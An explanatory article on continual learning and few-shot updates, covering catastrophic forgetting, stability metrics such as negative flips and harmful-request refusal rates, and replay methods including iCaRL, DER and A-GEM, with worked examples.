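# Continual-learning methods and the stability of deployed models under few-shot updates

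## Few-shot updates and what they do to a trained network

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with models that keep training on new data after their initial training. Its main difficulty, known since the late 1980s, is that when a neural network trains on something new, its performance on what it learned before collapses. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Few-shot updates are particularly difficult because the trained model has to change based on very few examples, typically five for each new category.

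*Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Tao, Hong and colleagues, 2020) uses a smartphone photo album as its example. The manufacturer trains a classifier on a large collection of labelled pictures and ships it with the phone, where it sorts photos into preset categories such as dogs or beaches. Suppose an owner who makes pottery wants to add a category for pots. She will label perhaps five pictures, since labelling is tedious, and the manufacturer's training pictures are not on her phone. The updated classifier should recognise pots in new photos and still recognise dogs as well as before.

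### What one training step changes

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The feature extractor, which makes up most of the network, turns a picture x into a vector f(x), called the picture's representation. The classification head, which is the last layer, holds one weight vector wₖ for each class k and computes a raw score, or logit, oₖ = wₖ · f(x). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities pₖ = exp(oₖ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ), where the sum runs over all classes.

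Training compares these probabilities with the correct label. The cross-entropy loss for one picture is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class, so the loss is near zero when p is near one and grows as p shrinks. A gradient step moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and the learning rate, η, sets how far they move.

Forgetting comes from the way a gradient descent step on a new class lowers the logits of old ones. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a class's logit is p for a wrong class and p − 1 for the correct one, where p is the predicted probability of that class. Suppose the album has two old classes, dog and cat, and the first pot picture produces logits of 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for pot. The probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the loss is about 2.4. The step pushes the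 dog and cat logits down in proportion to 0.67 and 0.24, and the pot logit up in proportion to 0.91.

This is the right correction for the pot picture, but the gradient step changes weights that all pictures share, so it changes the logits of other pictures too. If only the head changes, the dog weight vector moves by −η × 0.67 × f(x), and the dog score of an old dog photo x′ changes by −η × 0.67 × f(x) · f(x′). The more the representation of x′ overlaps with that of the pot photo, the more its dog score falls, and its pot score rises at the same time. In ordinary training, dog pictures in the same batch counteract this change, but an update on pots alone includes no dog pictures. If the feature extractor changes too, as it does in plain fine-tuning (further training of the whole network on the new data), the representations of all old photos shift away from those the old classes' weight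 vectors were fitted to.

### The formal setting

Tao and colleagues define few-shot class-incremental learning as training a model on a sequence of labelled sets D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, one per session. Lₜ is the set of classes in Dₜ, and no class appears in more than one set. D₁ is large and covers the base classes. Each later set has C new classes with K examples of each, which is called "C-way K-shot", so a 5-way 5-shot session has 25 images. At session t, the head gains one output for each class in Lₜ, and the model trains only on Dₜ. The test then covers every class in L₁ through Lₜ, using a single head for all of them.

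That last condition makes the problem much harder. In task-incremental learning, a related problem, the model also receives each test picture's session number and only has to choose among that session's classes. A photo album doesn't provide this information. In domain-incremental learning, the classes stay the same but the inputs change. For example, a classifier that has learned to recognise cats in outdoor photos must then recognise them in indoor ones. *Few-shot Class-incremental Learning for Classification and Object Detection*, a survey by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), treats the few-shot problem as part of class-incremental learning, the general case in which new classes arrive in stages with any number of examples.

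Continual-learning methods do not always follow the rule that old data is gone. Zhang and colleagues note that some methods keep a few old samples and still count as solutions. How realistic the rule is depends on the application. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026), who work with factory data, write in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* that manufacturers often cannot store their past data for retraining because of volume, governance and system constraints. For the photo album, the obstacle would more likely be space on the phone or the phone maker's unwillingness to hand out its training set.

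### Forgetting the old, overfitting the new

Plain fine-tuning on the new pictures fails in two ways at once, which Tao and colleagues label "forgetting old" and "overfitting new".

Training a network on new examples can make it forget what it learned earlier. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on problems involving two. After one round of training on the twos, it could no longer answer the ones correctly. The effect persists in larger and newer networks. *Neuromorphic Continual Learning for Sequential Deployment of Nuclear Plant Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports on a detector trained on three tasks in turn, with no protection against forgetting. Its F1 score on the first task, which covered the plant's boiler, fell from a perfect 1.000 to 0.821 after training on the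 other two. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real events that the detector catches. Few operators would accept a loss of that size in a nuclear plant, even though it is less severe than the collapse in the 1989 experiment.

Forgetting happens because tasks share weights, as in the calculation above. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024) explain in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* that a network's knowledge lies in the combination of its parameters, and that training on new data changes parameters on which the old tasks depend. They point out that limiting how far the parameters may move, the obvious remedy, also limits what the network can learn from the new data. In this field, stability means keeping what the model has learned, and plasticity means being able to learn more. A network whose weights cannot move at all has perfect stability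 but no plasticity, a failure that Zhang and colleagues call intransigence. Nearly every method against forgetting is designed to improve the trade-off between stability and plasticity.

Overfitting concerns the new class. Training minimises the empirical risk, the average loss over the pictures at hand, as a stand-in for the expected risk, the average loss over all the pictures the model will ever meet. The empirical risk is a good stand-in with thousands of varied examples, but may be a very poor one with five. If all five pots stand on the same kitchen table, a network can bring its training loss close to zero by responding to the table. It will then miss a pot on a shelf and classify a plate of pasta on the same table, which belongs to an old class, as pottery. A badly drawn boundary around the new class therefore reduces accuracy on the old classes as well.

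Scarcity also worsens forgetting more directly. Tao and colleagues argue that learning from very few samples requires a larger learning rate and stronger gradients from the new classes' loss, which make it hard to keep the outputs for old classes stable. A small number of examples does no harm by itself, because one small step on five pictures barely changes a large network, but that step also barely teaches it the new class. To teach it more, the engineer raises the learning rate or trains on the same five pictures many times. In McCloskey and Cohen's experiments, the disruption of old knowledge grew with the amount of new learning. Stopping early therefore preserves the old classes better but leaves the new class less well learned.

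Repeated updates add to the damage. Zhang and colleagues observe that each session starts from the parameters the last one left, so an unreliable fit in one session carries over into the next. On a common benchmark of bird photographs, plain fine-tuning over a series of few-shot sessions reduced accuracy from 68.68% to 17.18%.

The same argument applies to data other than images. In *Network Intrusion Detection Adaptability under Spurious Labels* (2026), a classifier learns each new type of network attack from 5 to 10 labelled traffic flows. With one of the two classifiers tested, the F1 score over all classes stayed above 92% on one dataset whatever the number of flows, and was around 80% on another. The dataset affected the score far more than increasing the number of examples from five to ten.

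### How fine-tuning a language model differs

A few-shot update changes a model's weights. In work on language models, however, "few-shot" usually refers to examples that a user writes into the prompt, which change the model's answers for that conversation without changing its weights.

Fine-tuning a language model on a small dataset changes its weights, but the problem differs from the album's. The model's head assigns a logit to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a fixed vocabulary, so fine-tuning adds no classes or outputs. It applies the cross-entropy loss to the next token and changes which text the model produces in which circumstances, which is closer to domain-incremental learning.

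An update can still harm old behaviour because it changes shared weights. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) studies a small language model that learns from its users' feedback during use, and reports forgetting in an experiment where the lessons covered the model's skills unevenly. Fine-tuning can also weaken the safety training that makes a model decline harmful requests. Such losses are harder to check for in a language model than in a classifier. A tester can try every category a classifier has learned, but a language model's behaviour has no such finite list, so the tester finds only the damage that the chosen tests cover.

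### Which deployed models change in this way

Industry has some of the clearest cases of models that must learn after deployment, though often with plenty of data. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied five years of Bosch maintenance records covering 25 product configurations. Whenever a new configuration enters production, the model that predicts maintenance needs has to learn from its data and remain accurate on earlier configurations still in production. The machines often generate too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain on it repeatedly. Feuerriegel combined continual-learning methods with robust optimisation, which guards decisions against errors in their inputs, and compared them with plain fine-tuning, domain adaptation, online learning and separate models for each configuration. The continual-learning methods predicted better and lowered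 cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to these baselines.

The Bosch updates were not few-shot. Data was abundant but storage was limited, and the problem was domain-incremental, with no new classes. The study is therefore good evidence that forgetting costs money in a working factory, but it offers little evidence about learning from five examples. The 40% is also hard to attribute to reduced forgetting alone, because the robust optimisation may account for part of it.

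Other industrial work also deals with changing operating conditions. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) covers models that fail once plant conditions have drifted from the training data, and warns that a model re-tuned to the new conditions may predict the historical data badly. In visual inspection, Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) announced a feature from MVTec, a maker of machine-vision software, for adapting deep-learning models to changing production environments. Research on recognition that runs on the device itself is also moving towards factory conditions. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) tests defect detectors both on a sequence of separate tasks and on images whose colour or sharpness drifts.

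Where recent data is plentiful and cheap to store, engineers can avoid much of the problem by retraining on it. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a model that predicts how fast AI training jobs will run on different hardware. A pipeline retrains the model every night on the last 30 days of data, about 750,000 job attempts, and publishes each result as a fixed, numbered version. Few-shot class-incremental learning is meant for applications without such data. Much of it remains research, and Zhang and colleagues judged in 2023 that the methods still fell short of practical needs.

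Large chat models are a separate case because their weights normally stay fixed between releases. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from around the turn of 2026, says this is true of frontier models generally. When a chatbot appears to remember a user, the system is giving the model text notes from earlier chats, which it stores in a separate database. Fixed weights are partly a safeguard, because malicious users could retrain a model that updated on every piece of feedback. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart of IBM gives a related reason, which is that what worked yesterday should still work today.

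This could change. The publication *Transformer* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, predicting that continual learning would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. It also describes Titans, a Google design in which a small memory module updates its own weights while the core model stays frozen. *Learning through Discernment*, one of the newest studies of learning after deployment, concerns small models rather than the large commercial ones.

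Customers can already change a large model's behaviour through fine-tuning services. Google's Vertex AI platform lets them adapt Gemini models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The adapted model may behave differently even on requests that the customer's examples didn't cover.

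## How stability is measured

When an engineer says a photo classifier "stayed stable" after learning to recognise pots, she may mean that it recognises dogs as often as before. She may mean, more strictly, that it gives the same answer as before on every old photo, or that its internal representations have hardly changed. For a language model, stability usually means that it still refuses the requests it used to refuse. An updated model can pass one of these tests and fail the others. A model that has learned nothing since its first session can still score well on the accuracy measures most common in few-shot class-incremental learning.

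### Accuracy on old and new classes

Let A(t, j) be the model's accuracy on the classes of session j after it has trained on session t. A(1, 1) is then its accuracy on the base classes before any update, and A(9, 1) is its accuracy on the same classes after eight few-shot sessions. Average accuracy after session t gives every class the same weight:

aAcc(t) = Σⱼ |Lⱼ| · A(t, j) / Σⱼ |Lⱼ|

Both sums run over sessions 1 to t, and |Lⱼ| is the number of classes in session j. Some papers report the value after the last session, and others report the mean of the values after each session.

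Forgetting compares each group of classes with its own best past result:

F(T) = (1 / (T − 1)) · Σⱼ [maxᵢ A(i, j) − A(T, j)]

Here T is the last session, j runs from 1 to T − 1, and i runs from j to T − 1. Each term is the drop from the model's best earlier accuracy on those classes.

*Rethinking Few-shot Class-incremental Learning* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) shows how little we can learn from final average accuracy and forgetting. It describes a hypothetical "lazy" model on a benchmark with 60 base classes and 40 new ones, which arrive in eight sessions of five. The model reaches 85% accuracy on the base classes but learns none of the new ones. Its final average accuracy is (60 × 85% + 40 × 0%) / 100 = 51%. Its forgetting is zero, because its accuracy on the base classes never falls and its accuracy on the new classes was never above zero.

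The lazy model's average over all nine sessions is high, at 65.49%, because the early sessions include few new classes. That would beat 16 of the 19 methods that Tang and colleagues compare on miniImageNet, a standard benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. The comparison somewhat favors the lazy model, because its 85% starting accuracy is an assumption and no real method in the table starts above 84.2%. But even when both start at the same accuracy, one method, CLOM, does only slightly better. It starts at 72.1% on the base classes and averages 57.2%, while a lazy model with that start would average about 55.6%.

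Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning from an Open-Set Perspective*, propose harmonic accuracy as a remedy. With A_b for the accuracy on base classes and A_n for the accuracy on new ones, it is

A_h = 2 · A_b · A_n / (A_b + A_n)

Harmonic accuracy is zero if either accuracy is zero, so the lazy model scores 0%. It also shows differences that are less visible in average accuracy. On CIFAR-100, another 100-class benchmark, Peng and colleagues' own method finished with an average accuracy of 54.1% when it had five examples of each new class and 47.5% when it had one, while its harmonic accuracy fell from 50.6% to 26.5%.

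Harmonic accuracy treats old and new classes symmetrically, which Tang and colleagues list among its weaknesses. A model with 80% accuracy on base classes and 20% on new ones scores 32%, and so does a model with the two figures reversed. Harmonic accuracy can also rise when a model forgets, even if the update is a bad one for someone who mainly wants to preserve accuracy on the old classes. For example, if base accuracy falls from 70% to 50% while new-class accuracy rises from 30% to 50%, harmonic accuracy rises from 42% to 50%.

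Tang and colleagues' alternative, generalised accuracy or gAcc, makes the weight on the base classes explicit:

gAcc(t, α) = [α · r · A(t, 1) + Σⱼ A(t, j)] / [α · r + t − 1]

The sum runs over the few-shot sessions, from 2 to t, and r is the number of base classes divided by the number of new classes per session, here 60 / 5 = 12. The parameter α ranges from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the formula gives average accuracy, at α = 1/12 it weights every session equally, and at α = 0 it counts only the new classes. After its last session, the lazy model scores (12 × 85%) / 20 = 51% at α = 1, 85% / 9 = 9.4% at α = 1/12, and 0% at α = 0.

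To obtain a single score, Tang and colleagues take the area under the curve of gAcc as α goes from 0 to 1. The lazy model's area is about 33% after the last session and 49.92% averaged over all nine. They describe this as far below other methods, yet five of the 14 methods for which they give an area on miniImageNet score lower still. Those five had a worse first session, with base accuracies between 64% and 76%, and a lazy model with the same start would fall below each of them. So the area mixes the quality of the base training with what the model learned afterwards. The plain accuracy on new classes is easier to read, as these miniImageNet results show:

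| Model | Average accuracy, all sessions | New-class accuracy, few-shot sessions | gAcc area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy model (hypothetical) | 65.49% | 0% | 49.92% |
| CLOM | 57.23% | 10.28% | 46.11% |
| C-FSCIL | 55.40% | 33.99% | 50.46% |
| Frozen vision transformer | 68.74% | 22.81% | 57.87% |
| The same, with Tang and colleagues' added module | 68.80% | 42.99% | 62.20% |

The added module leaves average accuracy almost unchanged and nearly doubles accuracy on the new classes. But these weightings may not match how people use the model. If 95% of an owner's photos show old categories such as dogs and beaches, even α = 1 gives the new classes too much weight. Reporting base-class and new-class accuracy separately, before and after the update, lets readers choose their own weighting.

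### Right answers that turn wrong

Accuracy on the old classes can stay level while the individual answers change. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 900 of 1,000 test photos before an update and 910 after it. It may have corrected 50 old mistakes and made 40 new ones. Given only these totals, the number of new mistakes could be anywhere from 0 to 90.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call these new mistakes negative flips. Their negative flip rate is the share of test cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, which is 4% in the example. They had in mind photo software, where a new mistake on a familiar picture feels like a step backwards even if the model makes fewer mistakes overall. Flips can also break other software that relies on the classifier's answers. A developer can bring the rate to zero by shipping the old model again,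 so the rate is only informative alongside the new model's accuracy.

Many flips occur even when nothing about the model or its data has changed. Yan and colleagues trained the same small network twice on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The two runs had almost the same error rate, 30.24% and 30.29%, but 6.44% of the test pictures went from right to wrong. If the two networks had made their errors independently, the figure would have been about 21%, so they share many mistakes but not all. Flips still occurred when both runs started from the same pretrained weights. In a test of this kind on photographs of plants and animals, 7.77% of the pictures went from right to wrong.

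Distillation with extra weight on the cases that the old model got right cut the rate of these flips on ImageNet to 2.35%, with a slightly higher error rate. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks in each version cut the flip rate to 1.70%, but few companies would run 16 networks instead of one.

Stability is harder to maintain when an update adds classes. In another of Yan and colleagues' experiments, the old model knew 500 ImageNet classes and the new one knew 1,000. On pictures from the original 500, the error rate rose from 19.30% to 23.65%, and 8.05% of the pictures flipped from right to wrong. The best distillation variant only reduced this to 7.07%. The new model had trained on the full data for the old classes, so forgetting should not explain the flips. Instead, it had 500 more possible wrong answers. Some of what the forgetting formula measures in class-incremental learning must therefore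 come from competition between old and new classes, which would occur even if a method forgot nothing.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) likewise reports that flips are most likely when classes are added, and that they can affect answers the model gave with high confidence. An engineer who rechecks only low-confidence answers will therefore miss some flips. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) counts losses of robustness as well as accuracy. Robustness is lost when the old model withstood an attacker's altered input and the new one does not. *RAGFlip* (2026) counts flips query by query when a company replaces the retriever, the component that finds documents for a search or question-answering system.

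### Flips between versions of a language model

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) provides the largest recent count for language models. It compares successive releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, rose by 2.1 percentage points from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, but Qwen3 missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly.

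Sheng and Lu report this as a flip rate of 29.3%, because they divide by the number of cases the old model got right. Yan and colleagues' formula divides by all 3,000 questions and gives about 12%. Readers comparing papers have to check which denominator each one uses.

The rate also depends heavily on the test. For the same pair of models, it was only 2.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems of which the old model already solved about nine in ten. On MMLU-Pro, the old model answered about four in ten questions correctly, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses that no update could be expected to preserve.

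Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tried to separate real changes from luck of this kind. He asked each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each, with some randomness in the answers, and applied the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. He divided the change in each question's success rate by the standard error of that change, and called the change reliable if the result was above 1.96 or below −1.96.

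Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, accuracy fell reliably on 10.3% of the questions and rose reliably on 11.0%, while total accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Comparing one answer from each model suggested a change on 329 questions, but 83 of these showed no reliable change over repeated answers. The comparison also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed.

Cacioli's evidence for Qwen is mixed. He found 254 reliable losses, but shuffling the labels that marked which version gave which answers could produce as many as 299. However, among the questions that changed reliably in either direction, the median shift was nine answers in ten, which random variation between answers would almost never produce.

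The losses also clustered by subject. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics while improving in law, economics and psychology. Qwen 3's average rose, but a law firm that upgraded for that reason would have got a model that was worse at law.

These were full version updates, which involve far more new training than few-shot updates, so the rates do not apply to few-shot updates. Testers can still use the same method. Before attributing changed answers to an update, they can ask the old model the same questions several times and measure how often its answers differ.

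Flips are hard to find after deployment, when the right answers are unknown. Sheng and Lu tested whether signals such as the new model's confidence could identify them. They scored each signal by the probability that it ranks a random flip above a random case that did not flip, so 0.5 is chance. On MMLU-Pro, low confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 among questions the old model had answered correctly. Without that filter, which requires knowing the answers, it scored only 0.59 to 0.63. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Of the three cases they report, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a small programming test.

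### Unchanged representations

Comparing the vectors inside the network is another way to check stability, and it needs no labelled answers. Sheng and Lu define representation drift as 1 − cos(h_old, h_new), where h_old and h_new are the model's last-layer vectors for the same text before and after the update. The drift is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

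Drift is not a reliable guide to whether a model's answers change. A logit is w · f(x), the dot product of a class's weight vector and the input's representation. If an update rotates every representation and every weight vector in the same way, the logits stay the same, although the drift may be large. A network with a frozen feature extractor has no drift, but its answer for an old dog photo can still change if the logit of a new class overtakes the dog logit. Small drift is therefore weak evidence of stable answers, and researchers have found that some feature extractors barely change during training even when they aren't frozen.

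Sheng and Lu's results fit this. In the three version updates where they could compute drift, it identified flips with scores of 0.56, 0.71 and 0.65 on MMLU-Pro and no higher than 0.59 on GSM8K. But they ranked questions within a single update, so updates with less drift overall may still cause fewer flips.

### Refusals of harmful and harmless requests

An update should preserve the pattern of refusals that a model learned in safety training, and testers need a separate measure for each way that pattern can fail. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that it declines because they look harmful, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process.

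A model can achieve an attack success rate of 0% by refusing every request, or avoid over-refusal entirely by answering every request. Suppose a tester sends 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests. Before an update, the model answers 50 of the harmful ones and declines 20 of the harmless ones. Afterwards it answers 20 and declines 150. The attack success rate has fallen from 10% to 4%, but over-refusal has risen from 4% to 30%. The update has mostly made the model more reluctant to answer, but a tester who measured only the attack success rate would see a clear improvement.

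Measured attack success also depends on how testers score the replies. An update on a few examples can damage a model so badly that it replies to harmful requests with nonsense. The nonsense counts as a successful attack if the scorer checks only for refusal phrases, but as safe if the scorer checks whether the reply would help someone do harm. Attack success rates are therefore hard to compare between papers that use different scoring rules, and testers also need to measure ordinary abilities to tell whether the model still works.

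An update can also change which requests a model refuses without changing how many it refuses. A model that answers 50 of 1,000 harmful requests both before and after an update has the same attack success rate, but it may be answering 50 different requests. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) counts these case-by-case changes in a model that is learning to abstain from unanswerable questions about images. Its method limits how many previously correct answers the model may lose by abstaining. The same count would suit safety training, where the cases to protect would be harmless requests that the old model answered well.

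Some researchers also measure how far a model's weights can move before its refusals fail. This indicates how large an update the model can withstand rather than the effect of a particular update.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

A test that finds no failures puts an upper limit on a model's failure rate but does not show that the rate is zero. If a model fails on a fraction p of requests, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3 / n, the highest failure rate that the tester cannot rule out with 95% confidence.

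If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. A model that failed once in 1,000 requests would pass all 3,000 tests about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence level takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. A single failure among the 3,000 raises the bound to about 1 in 630. In a service that receives a million comparable requests a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 1,000 failures daily.

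Standard image benchmarks have far too few test pictures per class to show that a single class has a very low error rate. One bird benchmark has 5,794 test pictures for 200 species, or about 29 per species. A perfect score on 29 pictures only shows that the error rate for that species is probably below 10%.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. Rewording each of 30 harmful requests a hundred times produces 3,000 prompts, but these may provide little more information than the original 30. The bound also covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. A person trying to get round a model's safety training does not choose requests at random, and may quickly find a phrasing that none of the 3,000 tests contained.

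## Replay buffers

Updating the classifier only on pots makes it worse at recognizing dogs, partly because the batch contains no dog pictures. A replay buffer addresses this with a small store of earlier examples that the engineer mixes into later training. For the photo album, the phone maker would have to ship a few pictures of every base class with the classifier.

### One training step with replay

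The simplest version is experience replay. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, draw 10 examples from the new data and 10 at random from the buffer, compute the gradient on all 20, and take a single step. The step therefore follows the average of the new-data gradient and the buffer gradient. Apart from a constant factor, the loss is

L = L_new + L_buffer

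where each term is the average cross-entropy on its half of the batch.

Suppose training on the pot pictures has lowered the dog probability of a stored dog photo x″ to 0.6. The derivative for the dog logit is then 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the photo's gradient moves the dog weight vector by +η × 0.4 × f(x″). If the probability were still 0.95, the factor would be only 0.05. The correction is therefore larger when the probability has fallen further, and it helps other dog photos to the extent that their representations overlap with that of x″.

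*Continual Learning with Strong Experience Replay* (2023) points out that replay would amount to training on all the data at once if the buffer held every old example. The method's difficulties arise because the buffer is small.

### Choosing what to store

A buffer can hold a fixed number of examples per class and grow with every session, or hold a fixed total and give each class a smaller share as classes are added. Many methods with a fixed total use reservoir sampling. Once the buffer is full, the n-th example to arrive replaces a random stored one with probability M/n, where M is the buffer's size. Every example seen so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer, and the engineer doesn't need to know the stream's length in advance.

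Reservoir sampling gives every picture an equal chance of being stored, which suits few-shot updates poorly. With 60 base classes of 500 pictures each, a buffer of 2,000 pictures, and a first session of 25 new pictures, each picture has a 6.7% chance of being in the buffer afterwards. A new class with five pictures therefore has about a 71% chance of keeping none of them. Reserving a quota of the buffer for each class avoids this. In experiments by Chaudhry and colleagues, quotas did better than reservoir sampling when the buffer averaged one picture per class, but worse when it had more room.

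The most common rule for selecting examples within a class is herding, which picks examples whose average representation stays close to the class average. As a simplified example, suppose each representation is a single number and five dog photos have the values 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11, with a mean of 5. Herding takes the 4 first because it is nearest to 5. It then takes the 7 because 4 and 7 average 5.5, which is closer to 5 than the average of 4 and any other remaining value. Herding produces a ranked list, so when a class's quota shrinks, the engineer can delete examples from the end and keep a good approximation of the mean. *Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also describes methods that store the examples about which the model is least certain, since those lie near the boundaries between classes.

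### iCaRL

*iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) introduced herding to class-incremental learning and combines stored pictures with two other ideas. When new classes arrive, the method records the current network's scores for the old classes on every picture, new or stored. It then trains the network to give the right answer for the new classes and to reproduce the recorded scores for the old ones, a technique called distillation.

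The other idea concerns how the model answers. iCaRL ignores the network's output layer and computes a prototype for each class, the average representation μ_y of its stored pictures. It gives a new picture x the class whose prototype is nearest:

ŷ = argmin_y ‖f(x) − μ_y‖

If training changes the feature extractor, an ordinary classifier's weight vectors no longer fit the representations. iCaRL avoids this problem by recomputing its prototypes with the updated network, so it stores images rather than representations, which would go out of date.

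Rebuffi and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-100, with at most 2,000 stored pictures. These are accuracies averaged over all the stages of training:

| Variant | 2 classes at a time | 5 at a time | 50 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full iCaRL | 57.0% | 61.2% | 68.6% |
| iCaRL, answering with the output layer | 36.6% | 50.9% | 68.2% |
| Stored pictures in training only, no distillation | 57.0% | 56.7% | 61.5% |
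| Distillation only, no stored pictures | 11.7% | 32.6% | 64.5% |

The stored images account for most of the benefit when updates are small and frequent. With two classes at a time, the third iCaRL variant, which is close to plain experience replay, did exactly as well as full iCaRL. Distillation helped when the classes came in larger groups. All these runs used 500 training images for each new class, a hundred times as many as a five-shot update.

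### Dark Experience Replay

A label records only that a picture shows a dog. The logits of a trained network also record that the picture looks somewhat like a cat and nothing like a beach. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, store these logits beside each picture. Their method, Dark Experience Replay or DER, minimises

L = L_new + α · E[‖z − h(x)‖²]

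where the average runs over stored pairs (x, z), z is the vector of logits that the network gave x when x entered the buffer, h(x) is the vector it gives now, and α sets the weight of the old behaviour. If a dog photo had logits of 2 for dog and 1 for cat, and now has 1.4 and 1.3, its penalty is 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45.

The penalty falls to zero once the model reproduces the stored logits, whereas cross-entropy on a label keeps pushing the probability of the labelled class towards one long after the model has recovered its old prediction. But stored logits can also preserve a poor prediction, such as when an image entered the buffer before the network had learned its class. A variant called DER++ therefore adds a cross-entropy loss on stored labels.

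Buzzega and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, by presenting the classes two at a time. A network trained on all the classes together reached 92.20% accuracy. A network trained with no protection against forgetting finished at 19.62%, about what a model would score if it only answered with the last two classes.

| Method | 200 stored | 500 stored | 5,120 stored |
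|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 44.79% | 57.74% | 82.47% |
| DER | 61.93% | 70.51% | 83.81% |
| DER++ | 64.88% | 72.70% | 85.24% |
| iCaRL | 49.02% | 47.55% | 55.07% |
| A-GEM | 20.04% | 22.67% | 21.99% |

Storing logits adds 17 points to plain replay when the buffer holds 200 pictures and about one point when it holds 5,120, so it helps most when the buffer is small. The logits take up almost no extra space, since they add ten numbers to the 3,072 that make up each picture.

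The number of stored pictures per class is a better guide to accuracy than the total. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so a buffer of 200 pictures holds an average of one per class. With that buffer, DER++ finished at 10.96% accuracy, compared with 7.92% with no protection against forgetting and 59.99% for joint training. With 5,120 pictures, or about 26 per class, it reached 39.02%.

Smaller buffers seem to work better in easier settings. When Chaudhry and colleagues told the model which group of five CIFAR-100 classes each test picture came from, storing one picture per class raised accuracy from 40.6% to 56.2%. Storing thirteen per class raised it to 68.5%, about the same as joint training (68.3%), though each method saw the new pictures only once and the jointly trained network may have needed more training. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, *Experience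 Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) reports only slightly more forgetting with a buffer of 5 million video frames than with one of 450 million, out of 900 million in total. However, 5 million frames is still a large amount of data to store.

### Using the buffer as a constraint

A-GEM, the last method in the table, uses its stored examples to check each training step rather than to train on. The idea comes from gradient episodic memory (GEM), a 2017 method by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato that forbids any step expected to raise the loss on the stored examples of any earlier task. GEM is slow when there are many tasks, because each step has to satisfy a separate constraint for every earlier one. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) replaces these with a single constraint on the average loss across those tasks.

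Let g be the gradient of the loss on the new data, and r the gradient on a random batch from the buffer. A step moves the parameters by −η g̃, where g̃ is the direction the method settles on. For a small step, the buffer loss changes by approximately −η g̃ · r, so it doesn't rise as long as g̃ · r ≥ 0. If g already satisfies this, A-GEM uses it unchanged. Otherwise it looks for the closest direction that does:

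minimise ½‖g − g̃‖² subject to g̃ · r ≥ 0

The Lagrangian is ½‖g − g̃‖² − λ g̃ · r. Setting its derivative with respect to g̃ to zero gives g̃ = g + λr. The constraint must hold with equality here, because moving any further from g would be wasted, so (g + λr) · r = 0 and λ = −(g · r) / (r · r). The result is

g̃ = g − [(g · r) / (r · r)] r

If the gradient of the new loss is g = (1, −2) and the gradient of the buffer loss is r = (1, 1), their dot product is −1, so the two conflict. Since r · r = 2, the projected gradient is g + ½r = (1.5, −1.5), which is at right angles to r. With a learning rate of 0.1, the original step would lower the new loss by about 0.5 and raise the buffer loss by about 0.1. The projected step would lower the new loss by about 0.45 and, to first order, leave the buffer loss unchanged. Plain replay would follow the average of g and r, which is (1, −0.5), and would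 lower the new loss by only about 0.2 but also lower the buffer loss by about 0.05.

The protection holds only to first order because loss surfaces curve. The next term in the expansion is ½η² g̃ᵀHg̃, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the buffer loss. If H is the identity matrix, the projected step in the example raises the buffer loss by ½ × 0.01 × 4.5 = 0.0225. This rise is small, but each check covers only the next step from the current parameters, so such rises can add up over many steps. They also grow with the square of the learning rate, which is a drawback for few-shot updates, since these need a larger learning rate according to Tao and colleagues.

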